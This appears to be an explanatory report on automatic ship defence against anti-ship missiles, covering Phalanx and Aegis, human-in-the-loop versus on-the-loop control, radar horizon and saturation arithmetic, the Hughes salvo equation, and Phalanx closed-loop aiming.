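# Automatic Defence Against Missile Attack: Phalanx, Aegis and the Limits of Human Reaction Time

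## What automatic ship defence is and why it was built

Automatic ship defence uses radars, computers and weapons that can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire on it without a person approving the shot. Its main target is the guided anti-ship missile. The hardest type to detect is the sea-skimmer, which flies a few metres above the water and stays below the ship's radar horizon until late in its flight. The best-known systems are the American Phalanx and Aegis. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that was first installed in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy. Aegis, which joined the fleet in 1983 with the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, is a combat system that links a ship's radars, computers, consoles and weapons. Armies use related systems on land to protect bases and cities.

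### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attempt to destroy one target, from the decision to fire to the check of the result. A good deal of work comes before that decision, and navies teach the whole as the "detect-to-engage" sequence. A training text that the Federation of American Scientists hosts makes the point that every weapon system performs the same functions, whatever it shoots. In order, they are these:

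1. Detect. A radar picks up a new echo, or a receiver picks up the missile's own radar.
2. Track. A computer links successive echoes into a track, its running record of one detected object, with position, speed, heading and assigned identity.
3. Identify. Someone or something labels the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.
4. Judge the threat. Is it coming this way, how soon will it arrive, and does it matter more than the other tracks?
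5. Assign a weapon. In a group of ships this also means choosing which ship shoots.
6. Fire, and guide the weapon to the target if it needs guiding.
7. Assess the result, then shoot again or stop.

Phillips, in *Battle Group Operations* (1981), described such a sequence for a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away and travelling at three times the speed of sound. The whole sequence, including a second shot if the first missed, had to take less than three minutes. A fleet might have to run several dozen of these sequences at once.

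A person can take part in almost any of the steps, but is more useful at some than at others. Machines now do most of the work in the first two. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how software on an Aegis ship merges data from several sensors into one track file, after which operators choose the weapon. Human judgement fits most naturally in the middle steps, identifying the object and deciding whether to shoot at it. Phalanx can carry out every step without a person. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and cease-fire among the functions of a single mount.

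Identification causes most of the problems described later in this report. Its main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship transmits a coded radio question and a friendly aircraft's transponder, an automatic answering radio, transmits the coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply does little to show that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and airliners do not carry the military codes. Enemies have also imitated the signals of friendly aircraft. In 1944, Japanese suicide pilots imitated American IFF signals and followed American aircraft home to their carriers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet*.

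A weapon system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. In an example from a US Navy training text reproduced by Integrated Publishing, the ship does not fire until an officer acts. The officer follows an unknown aircraft on radar until it nears the range at which it could launch a missile. The aircraft's radar then switches from searching to tracking a single target, a sign that launch is imminent. The officer concludes under the rules of engagement that the aircraft has hostile intent, tells the team, and selects a surface-to-air missile.

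A system with a human on the loop fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Navies call this command by negation. The simplest case is a Phalanx in automatic mode, which fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the sailor at the console orders it to hold. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, puts the automatic modes of Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system in the same class. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that designers added those modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that crews can take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

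With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire unless the person approves the shot, so the ship may be hit if they do nothing. With a human on the loop, it fires unless the supervisor notices a mistake and stops it in time, which is a lot to ask in a fight that lasts seconds. People therefore make much of the real decision earlier, when they switch on the automatic mode in a particular place, with particular aircraft nearby. Even with a human in the loop, the officer who approves a shot usually relies on tracks and identities that a computer has put together.

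### The layers of a warship's defence

Navies rely on more than one weapon to stop a missile. Phillips divides the defence of an American carrier group into three zones, using distances that are forty-five years old but still a useful rough guide. From 100 to 300 nautical miles out (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), fighters from the carrier try to intercept enemy bombers, preferably before they launch their missiles. Between 2 and 100 nautical miles, ships fire long-range surface-to-air missiles that can protect their neighbours as well as themselves. Within about 5 nautical miles, each ship defends itself.

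Defences in that inner zone include short-range missiles, jamming and decoys. In jamming, the ship transmits signals that blind or mislead the missile's radar. Decoys include clouds of metal strips that return a larger echo than the ship does. Jamming and decoys make the missile miss rather than destroying it, and they can work very well. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Navy*, Israel gave a naval electronics officer, Herut Tsemach, the job of devising a shield against the Soviet Styx missile without having one to examine. Israeli boats beat Egyptian and Syrian missile boats in the 1973 war, and Naval Gazing, a naval history site, credits this largely to electronic warfare and the limits of the Styx itself.

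The last layer of defence is the close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range automatic gun or missile mount. It is meant to stop leakers, the attacking weapons that get through the outer layers. If a CIWS gun destroys a missile, it does so within a few hundred metres to a couple of kilometres of the ship, close enough that wreckage may still hit the ship.

Because the layers overlap, several ships may shoot at the same missile. Phillips points out that this wastes ammunition and leaves the group less able to deal with the next missile. A person or a computer therefore has to assign targets during the attack. This need for coordination was a large part of the case for automation, separate from the need to react quickly.

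### Okinawa, the Eilat and the Soviet bombers

The preference for fighting as far out as possible is older than the missiles. Pitrof (2025), in *The Kamikaze Throughline*, traces it to the US Navy's early failures against kamikazes, the Japanese suicide aircraft that first attacked on a large scale in the Philippines in October 1944. In that campaign, 115 of the 364 kamikazes that appeared over Allied ships hit one, compared with 23 of the 1,092 conventional attackers that came under fire.

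In the spring of 1945, Japanese kamikazes attacked ships off Okinawa in mass raids. The first and largest raid, on 6 and 7 April, involved 355 suicide aircraft and 340 other attackers and escorts, and hit 33 ships. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, kamikazes sank 26 ships, damaged 225 and killed at least 3,389 Americans over the whole campaign. They did this even though 517 of the 793 that attacked ships missed completely.

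Two lessons from these battles carried over to missiles. The first was that the defender could not rely on scaring off the attacker. Anti-aircraft fire had always worked partly by frightening pilots into turning away, but the fleet's headquarters noted in April 1945 that this effect was gone. The defender now had to destroy the aircraft or damage it so badly that the pilot lost control, just as a defender must destroy a missile or damage it too badly to steer.

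The second lesson was that ships had too little time to react. American doctrine expected the heavy 5-inch guns, with radar direction and proximity-fuzed shells, to open fire at 12,000 yards or more and shoot down most of the attackers. At Okinawa ships opened fire at 4,400 yards on average, and ships under attack at 3,700. Warning came too late, and in the Philippines the fire-control computers had already failed to keep up with fast-closing targets. The light 40- and 20-millimetre guns, which doctrine treated as the backup, shot down 80 percent of the kamikazes that fell to ships' guns at Okinawa. To save seconds, ships could release the light guns from central control and let them fire without a good aiming solution. The Navy was therefore giving up some control over individual shots long before it could delegate them to a computer.

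Research traces the first push to automate air defence to these raids, and fear of atomic bombers added to it. In 1956 the Navy began its Naval Tactical Data System, a shipboard computer network for tracking an air battle. The Center for Naval Analyses' *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* (1970) later made the comparison with missiles explicit. It re-examined the wartime records on the theory that a missile steering itself into a ship might behave much like a pilot trying to do the same. The analogy is fair for the defender's problem but less so for the speeds involved.

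The sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat, a former British ship from the Second World War, prompted that study. On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats fired Soviet-made missiles at it in international waters off Port Said, according to the Center for Israel Education. Steeljaw Scribe's *The Sinking of the INS Eilat* reports that 47 of the 199 people aboard died and 16 more were missing, and that a fourth missile struck the water where the ship had been, spraying the survivors with shrapnel and burning fuel. German bombers had sunk the Italian battleship Roma with guided bombs in 1943, but no ship had previously sunk another with an anti-ship missile, and the Egyptian boats were small coastal craft that many navies could afford. Michael Armstrong, who models missile combat mathematically, says in Brock University's *Brock's Armstrong comments on significance of naval turning point anniversary*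 that the event "opened the eyes of navies around the world".

The US Navy was already at least partly aware of the threat because of Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union could not match the American carriers with its own, so it planned to attack them with land-based aircraft, and it had bombers with anti-ship missiles in service from 1953. Maksim Tokarev, a former Soviet naval officer, describes the plans in his 2014 article *Kamikazes*. The doctrine at first assigned up to 70 bombers to each American carrier. In the early 1980s the figure rose to about 100, of which 70 to 80 would carry missiles. The newer bomber, the Backfire, could carry three missiles in theory, but experienced crews insisted on one because the extra missiles reduced its speed and range too much. Even with one missile per bomber, a raid would involve 70 to 80 missiles, each weighing nearly six tons and flying at three times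 the speed of sound. Soviet planners expected to lose half the bombers, according to the Lowy Institute's summary of the article, and Tokarev's title refers to these expected losses.

American defences of the time look thin against those numbers. In Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*, the naval historian Norman Friedman explains that each older ship had a few radar directors, and each director had to stay pointed at one target from the launch of the defending missile until it exploded. Six directors was about the most a ship could fit, and few had that many. Phillips gives a carrier three to six air-defence ships. With six ships, six directors on each and every director working, the group could in theory engage 36 missiles at once. The Navy feared a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive together than the defence can engage in the time it has.

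Aegis, the US Navy's answer to missile attack, has a history that goes back further than the sinking of the Eilat. Hone, Smith and Easton, in *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1*, start with threat forecasts from 1958 and a system called Typhon, begun in 1959, which was meant to track 20 contacts simultaneously. Typhon's radars were heavy and unreliable and used too much power, and the secretary of defence cancelled it in 1963. Its successor was named Aegis in December 1969. The central idea was a radar that steers its beam electronically, so it can switch between targets almost instantly without waiting for an antenna to turn. One Defense Media Network article calls the sinking of the Eilat a catalysing event for the programme. That seems right in the sense that the sinking made the case easier to argue, but the work had already begun. Even afterwards, Admiral Elmo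 Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, considered cancelling Aegis over its cost. In July 1972 test flights of Harpoon, the Navy's own new anti-ship missile, showed how good such weapons were becoming, and he approved a production schedule that November.

The same worry led to Phalanx. If some missiles will always get through, a ship needs a weapon that can stop one at very short notice. General Dynamics started with the Army's Vulcan, a self-propelled anti-aircraft gun, and built an automated version for ships. A prototype went aboard USS King in 1973 and full trials followed on USS Bigelow in 1977, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Production began the next year.

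Other navies reached similar designs. The Dutch Goalkeeper is similar to Phalanx but larger, with a seven-barrelled 30-millimetre gun that fires heavier shells and has a longer range. The Russian AK-630 is also a 30-millimetre rotary gun, but it relies on a radar mounted elsewhere on the ship, whereas Phalanx carries its own. Pantsir-M, a later Russian system, combines guns and short-range missiles on one mount. The American SeaRAM, described by the naval blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, keeps the Phalanx mount but replaces the gun with a launcher for the Rolling Airframe Missile. The missile can destroy its target at a greater distance than the gun, so less of the wreckage reaches the ship.

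## How much time an attack leaves and how a defence is overloaded

A ship's time to deal with a sea-skimming missile starts when the missile comes over the radar horizon. Radar waves travel in almost straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and distant enough.

### The radar horizon

From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the line of sight touches the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, which lets them reach a little further. Engineers allow for this by using a radius of about 8,500 kilometres, a third larger than the Earth's real radius. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12 × √h. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

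distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

An antenna 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when the missile is 27.6 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, roughly two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about 32 seconds.

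Because of the square root, the horizon distance grows more slowly than the antenna's height. Doubling the height to 40 metres moves the horizon out to 35.3 kilometres, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. A ship can carry only so much weight that high before it becomes unstable. The attacker can also shorten the warning time by flying the missile lower. For the ship with the 20-metre antenna, a missile that flies at 2 metres instead of 5 appears 3.4 kilometres closer, which removes 11 seconds against the slower missile and 4 against the faster one.

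In ordinary weather, these times are overestimates. Sea waves also reflect radar energy, and the ship has to distinguish the missile from these reflections, so the first firm detection may come well inside the horizon. Each kilometre the missile travels inside the horizon before the ship detects it reduces the time available by 3.3 seconds for the slower missile and 1.2 seconds for the faster one. Layers of warm or humid air can, however, carry radar waves further along the surface.

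### Ten missiles at once

The following raid is invented, but its arithmetic is typical. Ten missiles come over the horizon together. The ship takes 12 seconds to turn the radar echoes into tracks. Each of its three guidance channels can steer a defending missile onto one target at a time, and each engagement occupies a channel for 16 seconds. Each shot succeeds with probability 0.7, the value that *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) uses for surface-to-air missiles in its computer model of an Aegis cruiser's air-defence team. A leaker here is a missile that gets past these shots, though the ship's decoys and close-in gun could still stop it.

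In the first case, a machine makes every decision instantly. Against the slow missiles, it has 80 seconds after the tracks form, enough for five rounds of three engagements, or 15 in all. It fires once at each of the ten missiles, then again at the survivors, of which there are three on average. If it fires at most twice at any missile, about 0.9 missiles get through on average. Further shots at the missiles that survive both would lower that to about 0.5.

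Now suppose that one officer has to approve every shot in turn and takes 10 seconds each time. The officer can approve eight shots in 80 seconds, but each engagement takes 16 seconds, so the last two approvals come too late. The ship completes six engagements and 5.8 missiles get through, compared with about 4.4 if all eight had finished in time.

Only 20 seconds remain before the fast missiles arrive once the tracks have formed. The machine completes one round of three shots in that time, and 7.9 missiles get through on average. The officer approves two shots, but neither finishes in time.

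The officer could also make one 10-second decision about the whole raid and leave the individual shots to the machine. The table includes that case.

| Who decides | Slow missiles: engagements completed | Slow missiles: leakers | Fast missiles: engagements completed | Fast missiles: leakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 15 | 0.9 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Officer approves the raid once | 12 | 1.7 | 0 | 10 |
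| Officer approves each shot | 6 | 5.8 | 0 | 10 |

An officer who handles each shot individually never keeps more than two of the three channels busy. More channels would not help this ship, because the targets are waiting for the officer. Automation removes that wait, and the gain is large against the slow missiles.

Once the queue is gone, its weapons limit the ship's defence. Against the fast missiles, the machine loses no time but still stops only two of the ten, so faster software would make almost no difference. Increasing the channels from three to six would double the number of shots and reduce the number of leakers to 5.8.

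The same limit explains why attackers try to saturate a defence. Suppose that twenty slow missiles arrive instead of ten. The machine still has 15 engagements, which destroy 10.5 missiles on average. The other 9.5 get through, compared with about one when ten arrive. An attack that may achieve nothing with ten missiles will probably cripple the ship with twenty.

The example is simpler than a real fight. In practice, engagements get shorter as the attacking missiles close in, because the defending missiles have less distance to fly. Attackers also find it hard to make ten missiles arrive in the same second, and every gap between arrivals helps the defence. But the five rounds take up the full 80 seconds. If the tracks took a second longer to form, the machine would have no time for its last round and would manage 12 engagements instead of 15.

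### The salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, worked out a formula for the same problem at the scale of fleets. His model treats missiles as arriving in bursts, whereas older models of naval combat treated gunfire as a steady stream that wore both sides down. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) reports the rules that Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares drew from the new model. The first is that a salvo exchange consists of separate pulses of combat power and has to be counted step by step.

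Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, writes the losses of a defending force B under attack from a force A as:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

- ΔB is the number of B's ships that one salvo puts out of action.
- A is the number of attacking ships.
- α is the number of well-aimed missiles that each attacking ship fires.
- B is the number of defending ships.
- b₃ is the number of well-aimed missiles that each defending ship can destroy.
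- b₁ is the number of hits it takes to put one defending ship out of action.

"Out of action" means unable to fight for the rest of the battle. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits as putting it out of action.

Suppose two ships attack three, and each attacker fires eight missiles that will hit unless destroyed. Each defender can destroy four, so together they stop 12 of the 16, and four hit. If two hits put a ship out of action, the salvo disables two of the three defenders.

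Small changes in these numbers have large effects. If the attackers fire ten missiles each instead of eight, the salvo grows by a quarter, but the number of hits doubles from four to eight, more than enough to disable all three ships. If instead each defender can destroy five missiles rather than four, only one missile hits. Hughes calls such situations unstable, and found that they become more likely as the attacker's combat power grows relative to the number of hits the defender can take. This is why he wanted tougher ships and more of them.

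The invented raid gives example values for b₃. With automatic firing, that ship could destroy an average of 10.5 slow missiles if enough of them came, or 4.2 if an officer had to approve each shot. Against fast missiles, the figures are 2.1 and zero. Putting a human in the loop rather than on the loop therefore cuts the ship's defensive strength by more than half, even though its weapons are the same.

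Hughes first fitted a simpler version of the model, with no separate term for the defence, to the Pacific carrier battles of 1942. In those battles, one carrier's air group could put about one enemy carrier out of action. By the Battle of the Marianas in June 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that the equation matched the result only after Hughes subtracted the aircraft they stopped. Much also depends on who strikes first. At the 1942 rate, a side with three carriers against two wins without loss if it strikes first, but is left with one carrier if the smaller side does.

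The equation rests on strong assumptions. Hughes assumes that all ships on one side are identical, that damage grows in proportion to hits, that both sides are within range of each other, and that the attackers spread their missiles evenly, though he points out that concentrating them on a few ships may work better. The most important assumption here is that the defence destroys every good missile until it is saturated and none after that. Real defences let some missiles through before they are saturated. In the invented raid, the machine had 15 shots for ten missiles, and on average almost one still got through. Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, built chance into the equations for this kind of reason.

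The equation also cannot predict the outcome of a particular battle. Hughes cites a thesis by T. R. Beall, who found that simple models reproduce historical naval battles well if the analyst already knows which ships fired, when, at whom and how accurately. Without that knowledge, even complex models fail. Modern data are also scarce. The Center for Maritime Strategy, writing while European frigates were serving in the Red Sea, noted that nobody had yet fired a mass missile salvo of the kind Hughes described at a naval force. The equation is still useful for seeing which quantities matter in such battles. It remains widely used, and Wills (2022) calls it a standard method.

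### How quickly people decide

The 10 seconds per approval in the invented raid is an assumption, and much of the result depends on it.

People can react far faster than that. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. The youngest and oldest groups differed by only about 20 milliseconds.

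Choosing between two responses takes more than twice as long. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers watched coloured letters appear one at a time. They pressed one button for a blue P and the other for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average and got 6.5 percent of the responses wrong. People who took longer tended to make fewer mistakes. Responses to the orange P and the blue F, which each shared a shape or colour with the blue P, took about 50 milliseconds longer than responses to the orange F, which shared neither.

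At that speed an officer could deal with ten missiles in under six seconds, and the queue for human decisions would hardly matter. If the error rate from the test carried over, the officer would also have about an even chance of pressing the wrong button at least once. It may not carry over, because the test sped up after correct answers and so pushed people towards mistakes. But the decisions in the test were easy, since the letter was in plain view and the rule for it never changed.

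An unknown radar track is a harder problem, because the officer has to work out what it is before choosing what to do. Published figures for how long this takes are rougher. Army Study Guide's *Visually Identify Threat Aircraft*, a page on an unofficial website, reproduces a US Army training task in which soldiers have 15 seconds from detection to name a threat aircraft and report it to their commander. That limit is a pass mark for identifying aircraft by sight, so it is only weak evidence of how long a naval officer needs to identify one on a radar screen.

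Calfee and Rowe come closer to the situation on a ship. They simulated an 11-person air-defence team, basing the simulated sailors on interviews with five experts who had five to fifteen years' experience. The experts proposed that a cautious officer takes up to 30 seconds to decide, a balanced one up to 20 and an aggressive one up to 10, with all times up to the maximum equally likely. The averages are therefore 15, 10 and 5 seconds. In the invented raid, the aggressive officer's average would allow 12 completed engagements against the slow missiles and leave 1.7 leakers, while the cautious officer's would allow four and leave 7.2. Against the fast missiles, none of the three officers would complete an engagement.

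These times are opinions, and the experts had doubts about how the model used them. Calfee and Rowe asked nine air-defence specialists to rate the simulation's realism on a seven-point scale. The effect of the senior officer's decision-making style scored lowest, at 4.33, while the effects of skill scored about 6. The simulation also suggests that speed should not be considered alone, because changing the senior officer from rested to exhausted altered task times by 4 percent on average but error rates by 67 percent.

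Experiments with real officers support the same conclusion. The US Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In the programme's early tests, experienced officers forgot or confused track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example, and remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one. They also tended to keep their first judgement of a track after new information arrived.

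Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, then tested whether better displays would help. Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions. In these missions, many tracks appeared in a short time and several were ambiguous. Each team had the new display for two missions and only the standard equipment for the other two, in varying order. The new display showed each track's history and the evidence for and against its being a threat, but left the decisions to the officers.

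With the new display, the teams picked out more of the critical tracks early in the mission and more often took defensive action in time. They also spent less time exchanging basic data aloud. Morrison and colleagues scored whether the teams acted when the rules of engagement required it, but do not give their decision times in seconds. The results show that part of the delay in a ship's control room came from the equipment, because officers had to remember and ask for information that a screen could have shown them. A navy can shorten that part of the delay without automating the decision.

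The evidence therefore supports the view that judging a track takes at least ten times as long as reacting to a signal, but it does not give a precise time for judging a track. Ten seconds is plausible for a doubtful track but probably too long for an obvious missile, such as one flying 5 metres above the sea at 850 metres per second, which no airliner does. However, ships measure the height of very low targets poorly, so even this missile is harder to identify on the screen than its height and speed suggest.

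### One approval per shot, or one per raid

People often justify automatic defences by saying that humans cannot keep up with missiles. Calfee and Rowe make the claim more carefully, writing that anti-ship missiles have become fast and agile enough that crews can fail to communicate, coordinate and react correctly in time. They also warn that full automation would be dangerous, because conditions vary so much that air defence needs human judgement.

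Both statements can be true because they are about different decisions. The argument that humans are too slow is strong if they must approve each shot, but much weaker if they make one decision about a whole raid. Against the slow missiles in the invented example, a single 10-second approval leaves the ship with one fewer round of fire and raises the number of leakers from 0.9 to 1.7. A navy might well accept that in waters full of civilian aircraft.

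Against the fast missiles, even a single approval takes too long, so people have to decide earlier whether to switch on the automatic mode. A captain usually knows hours in advance whether the ship will pass within range of hostile launchers and whether airliners or friendly aircraft will be nearby. The captain can also set beforehand the directions in which the weapons may fire and how fast and low a track must be to count as a target.

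Early decisions also have a drawback, because the captain approves a class of targets before seeing any of them. If a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder later meets the conditions, the earlier approval covers it too. A supervisor may not have time to catch the mistake. At 10 seconds a track, one person could check eight of the ten slow missiles before they arrived, but only two of the fast ones. That assumes full attention, which people find hard to sustain while watching a machine that is usually reliable.

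Only low or very fast targets leave the crew so little time. A powerful enough radar with its antenna 20 metres above the sea can detect an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away. At 250 metres per second, the airliner needs almost half an hour to reach the ship. An aircraft that has just taken off from a nearby airport leaves far less time, but usually still minutes. A navy that automates its response to sea-skimming missiles therefore has no need, for reasons of speed alone, to do the same for every aircraft on the screen.

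### Buying time back

Most of the calculation so far depends on the radar being on the ship. An early-warning aircraft at 8,000 metres has a horizon of about 378 kilometres against a missile flying at 5 metres. Its radar may not detect so small a target at that distance, particularly against the sea. But even if the aircraft reports the fast missiles only when they are 100 kilometres from the ship, the crew has 118 seconds instead of 32.

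How the ship can use the extra time depends on its weapons. If it has to guide its missiles with its own radar, it still cannot hit anything below its horizon. But the machine can have the tracks ready when the attacking missiles appear and use the full 32 seconds for shooting. That allows two rounds instead of one and reduces the number of leakers from 7.9 to 5.8. The warning helps more when an officer has to approve the shots. The 85 seconds before the missiles cross the horizon are enough to form the tracks and approve seven shots, one more than the ship can fire. In this example, human approval then no longer reduces the number of shots, whereas without the warning it prevented the ship from firing any.

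If the ship can also fire using the aircraft's data, with missiles that find the target themselves or take guidance from elsewhere, it can begin shooting well before the raid comes into its own view. The extra seconds help less than one might expect, because a defending missile takes longer to reach a distant target. Even so, this is the only one of these measures that gives the weapons as much extra time as it gives the crew.

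Other ships can also provide warning by sharing radar data over digital links. A ship on the side of the group facing the attack detects the missiles first, which gives the others time to prepare. But the links also spread errors, so if one ship misidentifies a track, the wrong identity can appear on every ship's screens. Warning also depends on having a ship or aircraft in the right place. Few navies have aircraft that can carry a large radar out to sea, and those that do cannot keep one over every frigate all the time.

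Decoys do not occupy a guidance channel, and one cloud of metal strips may work against several missiles at once. If decoys lured away three of the ten fast missiles before the ship opened fire, the machine's three shots would leave 4.9 leakers instead of 7.9, a bigger improvement than doubling the number of channels would bring.

*Distributed Maritime Operations*, an analysis from the maritime-security think tank CIMSEC, counts jamming, decoys and defensive missiles together as defensive power. Hughes separates them in a fuller version of his equation, because the result depends on when a decoy takes effect. In the earlier example, 16 missiles attack three ships that can destroy 12. If decoys draw off a quarter of the missiles before the ships fire, 12 remain and the ships can destroy them all. If the decoys work only on the missiles that survive the defensive fire, they draw off one of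 the remaining four, and three still hit.

The fuller version also has a term for alertness, a number between zero and one that multiplies the number of missiles a ship can destroy. Hughes uses it to account for crews that are inattentive or not ready enough. If the three ships in the example are only half ready, they stop six missiles instead of 12 and ten get through, though six hits would be enough to put all three ships out of action.

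## Phalanx: a gun that detects, tracks and fires by itself

The invented raid in the previous section left out the ship's last defence, which on most American warships is Phalanx. Its six-barrelled gun, two radars and computer sit on a single mount that weighs about six tonnes. It needs little more from the ship than electricity and cooling water, so even a supply ship with no other air defence can use it. It keeps working if the ship's main radars fail, but in its basic form it does not use their data.

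### One engagement, step by step

The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship and has to pick out a small, fast object close to the water. Waves, rain and nearby land return echoes far stronger than a missile's. Rzemien and Roulette explain in *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (1997) that the radar separates them by comparing the phase of successive echoes, meaning the point in its cycle that each radio wave has reached when it returns. Echoes from land and waves have nearly the same phase each time, but a missile's movement shifts the phase of its echo from pulse to pulse, and the computer looks for that shift.

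Each moving object then has to pass some simple tests. Public accounts usually give three:

- It must be getting closer. The computer discards anything that is moving away.
- It must be able to hit the ship. An object heading slightly to one side still counts if it could turn sharply enough at its present speed.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum.

All three tests concern how the object moves. The gun does not use IFF, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass them all.

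In automatic control, the Block 1 version ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres, according to NavWeaps. The mount swings towards the most urgent one. It can turn at about 115 degrees a second, so a quarter turn takes roughly one second, including the time to speed up and slow down. At around 8 kilometres the tracking radar takes over. It measures much more precisely than the search radar but covers only a small patch of sky.

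Sources differ on the range at which the gun opens fire. NavWeaps gives 3,600 metres for Block 1, while other accounts put it at about 2 kilometres. The maximum effective range is shorter, at 1,490 metres. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the range as "Classified".

The bullets' flight time explains some of the disagreement. Bullets leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres per second and then slow down. If they average 1,000 metres per second, they take 1.5 seconds to cover 1,490 metres, and the missile keeps approaching during that time. To hit a missile at that range, the gun has to fire when the missile is about 1.9 kilometres away if it travels at 300 metres per second, or about 2.8 kilometres away if it travels at 850. An opening range of 3,600 metres still looks early.

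The bullets are solid metal with no explosive. According to NavWeaps, they can stop a missile either by setting off its warhead or by damaging the airframe so badly that the air tears it apart. While the gun fires, the radar measures how far the bullets are missing by, and the computer corrects the aim. When the computer classifies the target as destroyed, the gun stops firing and turns to the next threat. That classification is also based on radar data, and a large piece of wreckage still moving towards the ship can look much like a missile.

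### How the gun corrects its own aim

An ordinary fire-control computer measures the target's position and speed, works out how long the bullets will take to arrive, and points the gun at the place where they should meet the target. To aim exactly, it would need to know the wind along the whole path, the speed of each bullet, the motion of the ship and any slight misalignment between radar and gun. At 1,490 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the bullets 2.6 metres, several times the width of a typical missile.

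Phalanx also aims its first bullets by forecast, but then measures the error. The tracking radar follows both the target and the stream of outgoing bullets, and the computer shifts the aim by the distance between them. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. It is a feedback loop, like a thermostat that keeps adjusting the heating according to the room's temperature. In its simplest form the rule is:

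new aim = old aim − measured miss

Suppose a crosswind the computer has not allowed for pushes the bullets 4 metres to the left at a range of 1,490 metres. The radar measures the miss, the computer turns the gun 0.15 degrees to the right, and the next bullets go where the missile is. The correction would be the same if a worn barrel or a slightly crooked mount had caused the miss. The computer therefore needs only a first estimate good enough to put the bullets near the target, not an exact forecast of wind or ship motion.

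The method works only if the error stays roughly the same until the corrected bullets arrive. A steady wind meets that condition, but a turning missile may not. If a missile 1,490 metres away begins a sideways turn of 1 g (an acceleration equal to gravity) just as the gun fires, it moves more than 6 metres off its expected path before the bullets arrive. At 500 metres, the same turn moves it only about 0.7 metres, because the bullets arrive sooner. The gun therefore becomes more accurate as the missile gets closer, but a hit at closer range protects the ship less.

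Feedback cannot remove random scatter either. Bullets from the same barrel fly in slightly different directions, and correcting the centre of the stream does not narrow it. Later versions have stiffer barrels, which reduce the scatter.

The loop also has a delay. If the radar measures the miss as the bullets pass the missile, the gun can make its first correction only after the first bullets have flown the whole way, and the corrected bullets must then cover the distance to the missile too. Against the 300-metre-per-second missile, each cycle reduces the remaining distance by 23 percent. If the first bullets reach it at 1,490 metres, the corrected ones reach it at 1,150 metres and those corrected a second time at 880. Against the faster missile, each cycle reduces the distance by 46 percent, so the figures are 1,490, 810 and 440 metres.

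### Five seconds and several missiles

A missile at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,490 metres in about 5 seconds, long enough for the gun to fire about 370 rounds at 75 rounds a second. A missile at 850 metres per second covers the same distance in 1.75 seconds, enough for about 130 rounds. Firing early, so that the first bullets arrive as the missile comes within effective range, adds about 110 rounds in both cases.

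The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, or nearly 21 seconds of continuous fire, so in a single raid the gun is likely to run out of time before it runs out of ammunition. This can be seen in an example where two missiles approach side by side, far enough apart that the gun has to deal with them separately. The example assumes that one correction is enough, that the gun destroys the first missile half a second after the corrected bullets reach it, and that the mount then needs 1.5 seconds to judge the result, turn and lock on to the other missile. These figures are invented and fairly favourable to the gun.

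| Event | Distance of the slow missiles (300 m/s) | Distance of the fast missiles (850 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gun opens fire | 1,940 m | 2,760 m |
| First bullets arrive | 1,490 m | 1,490 m |
| Corrected bullets arrive | 1,150 m | 810 m |
| Gun destroys one missile | 1,000 m | 380 m |
| Gun is ready to fire at the other | 550 m | It has already hit the ship |

If the missiles are slow, the gun destroys the second about 170 metres from the ship, and a third arriving with them would hit. If they are fast, the gun stops only one. Ranking six threats at 9,100 metres helps little, because the mount has one barrel cluster and one tracking radar and can shoot at only one target at a time.

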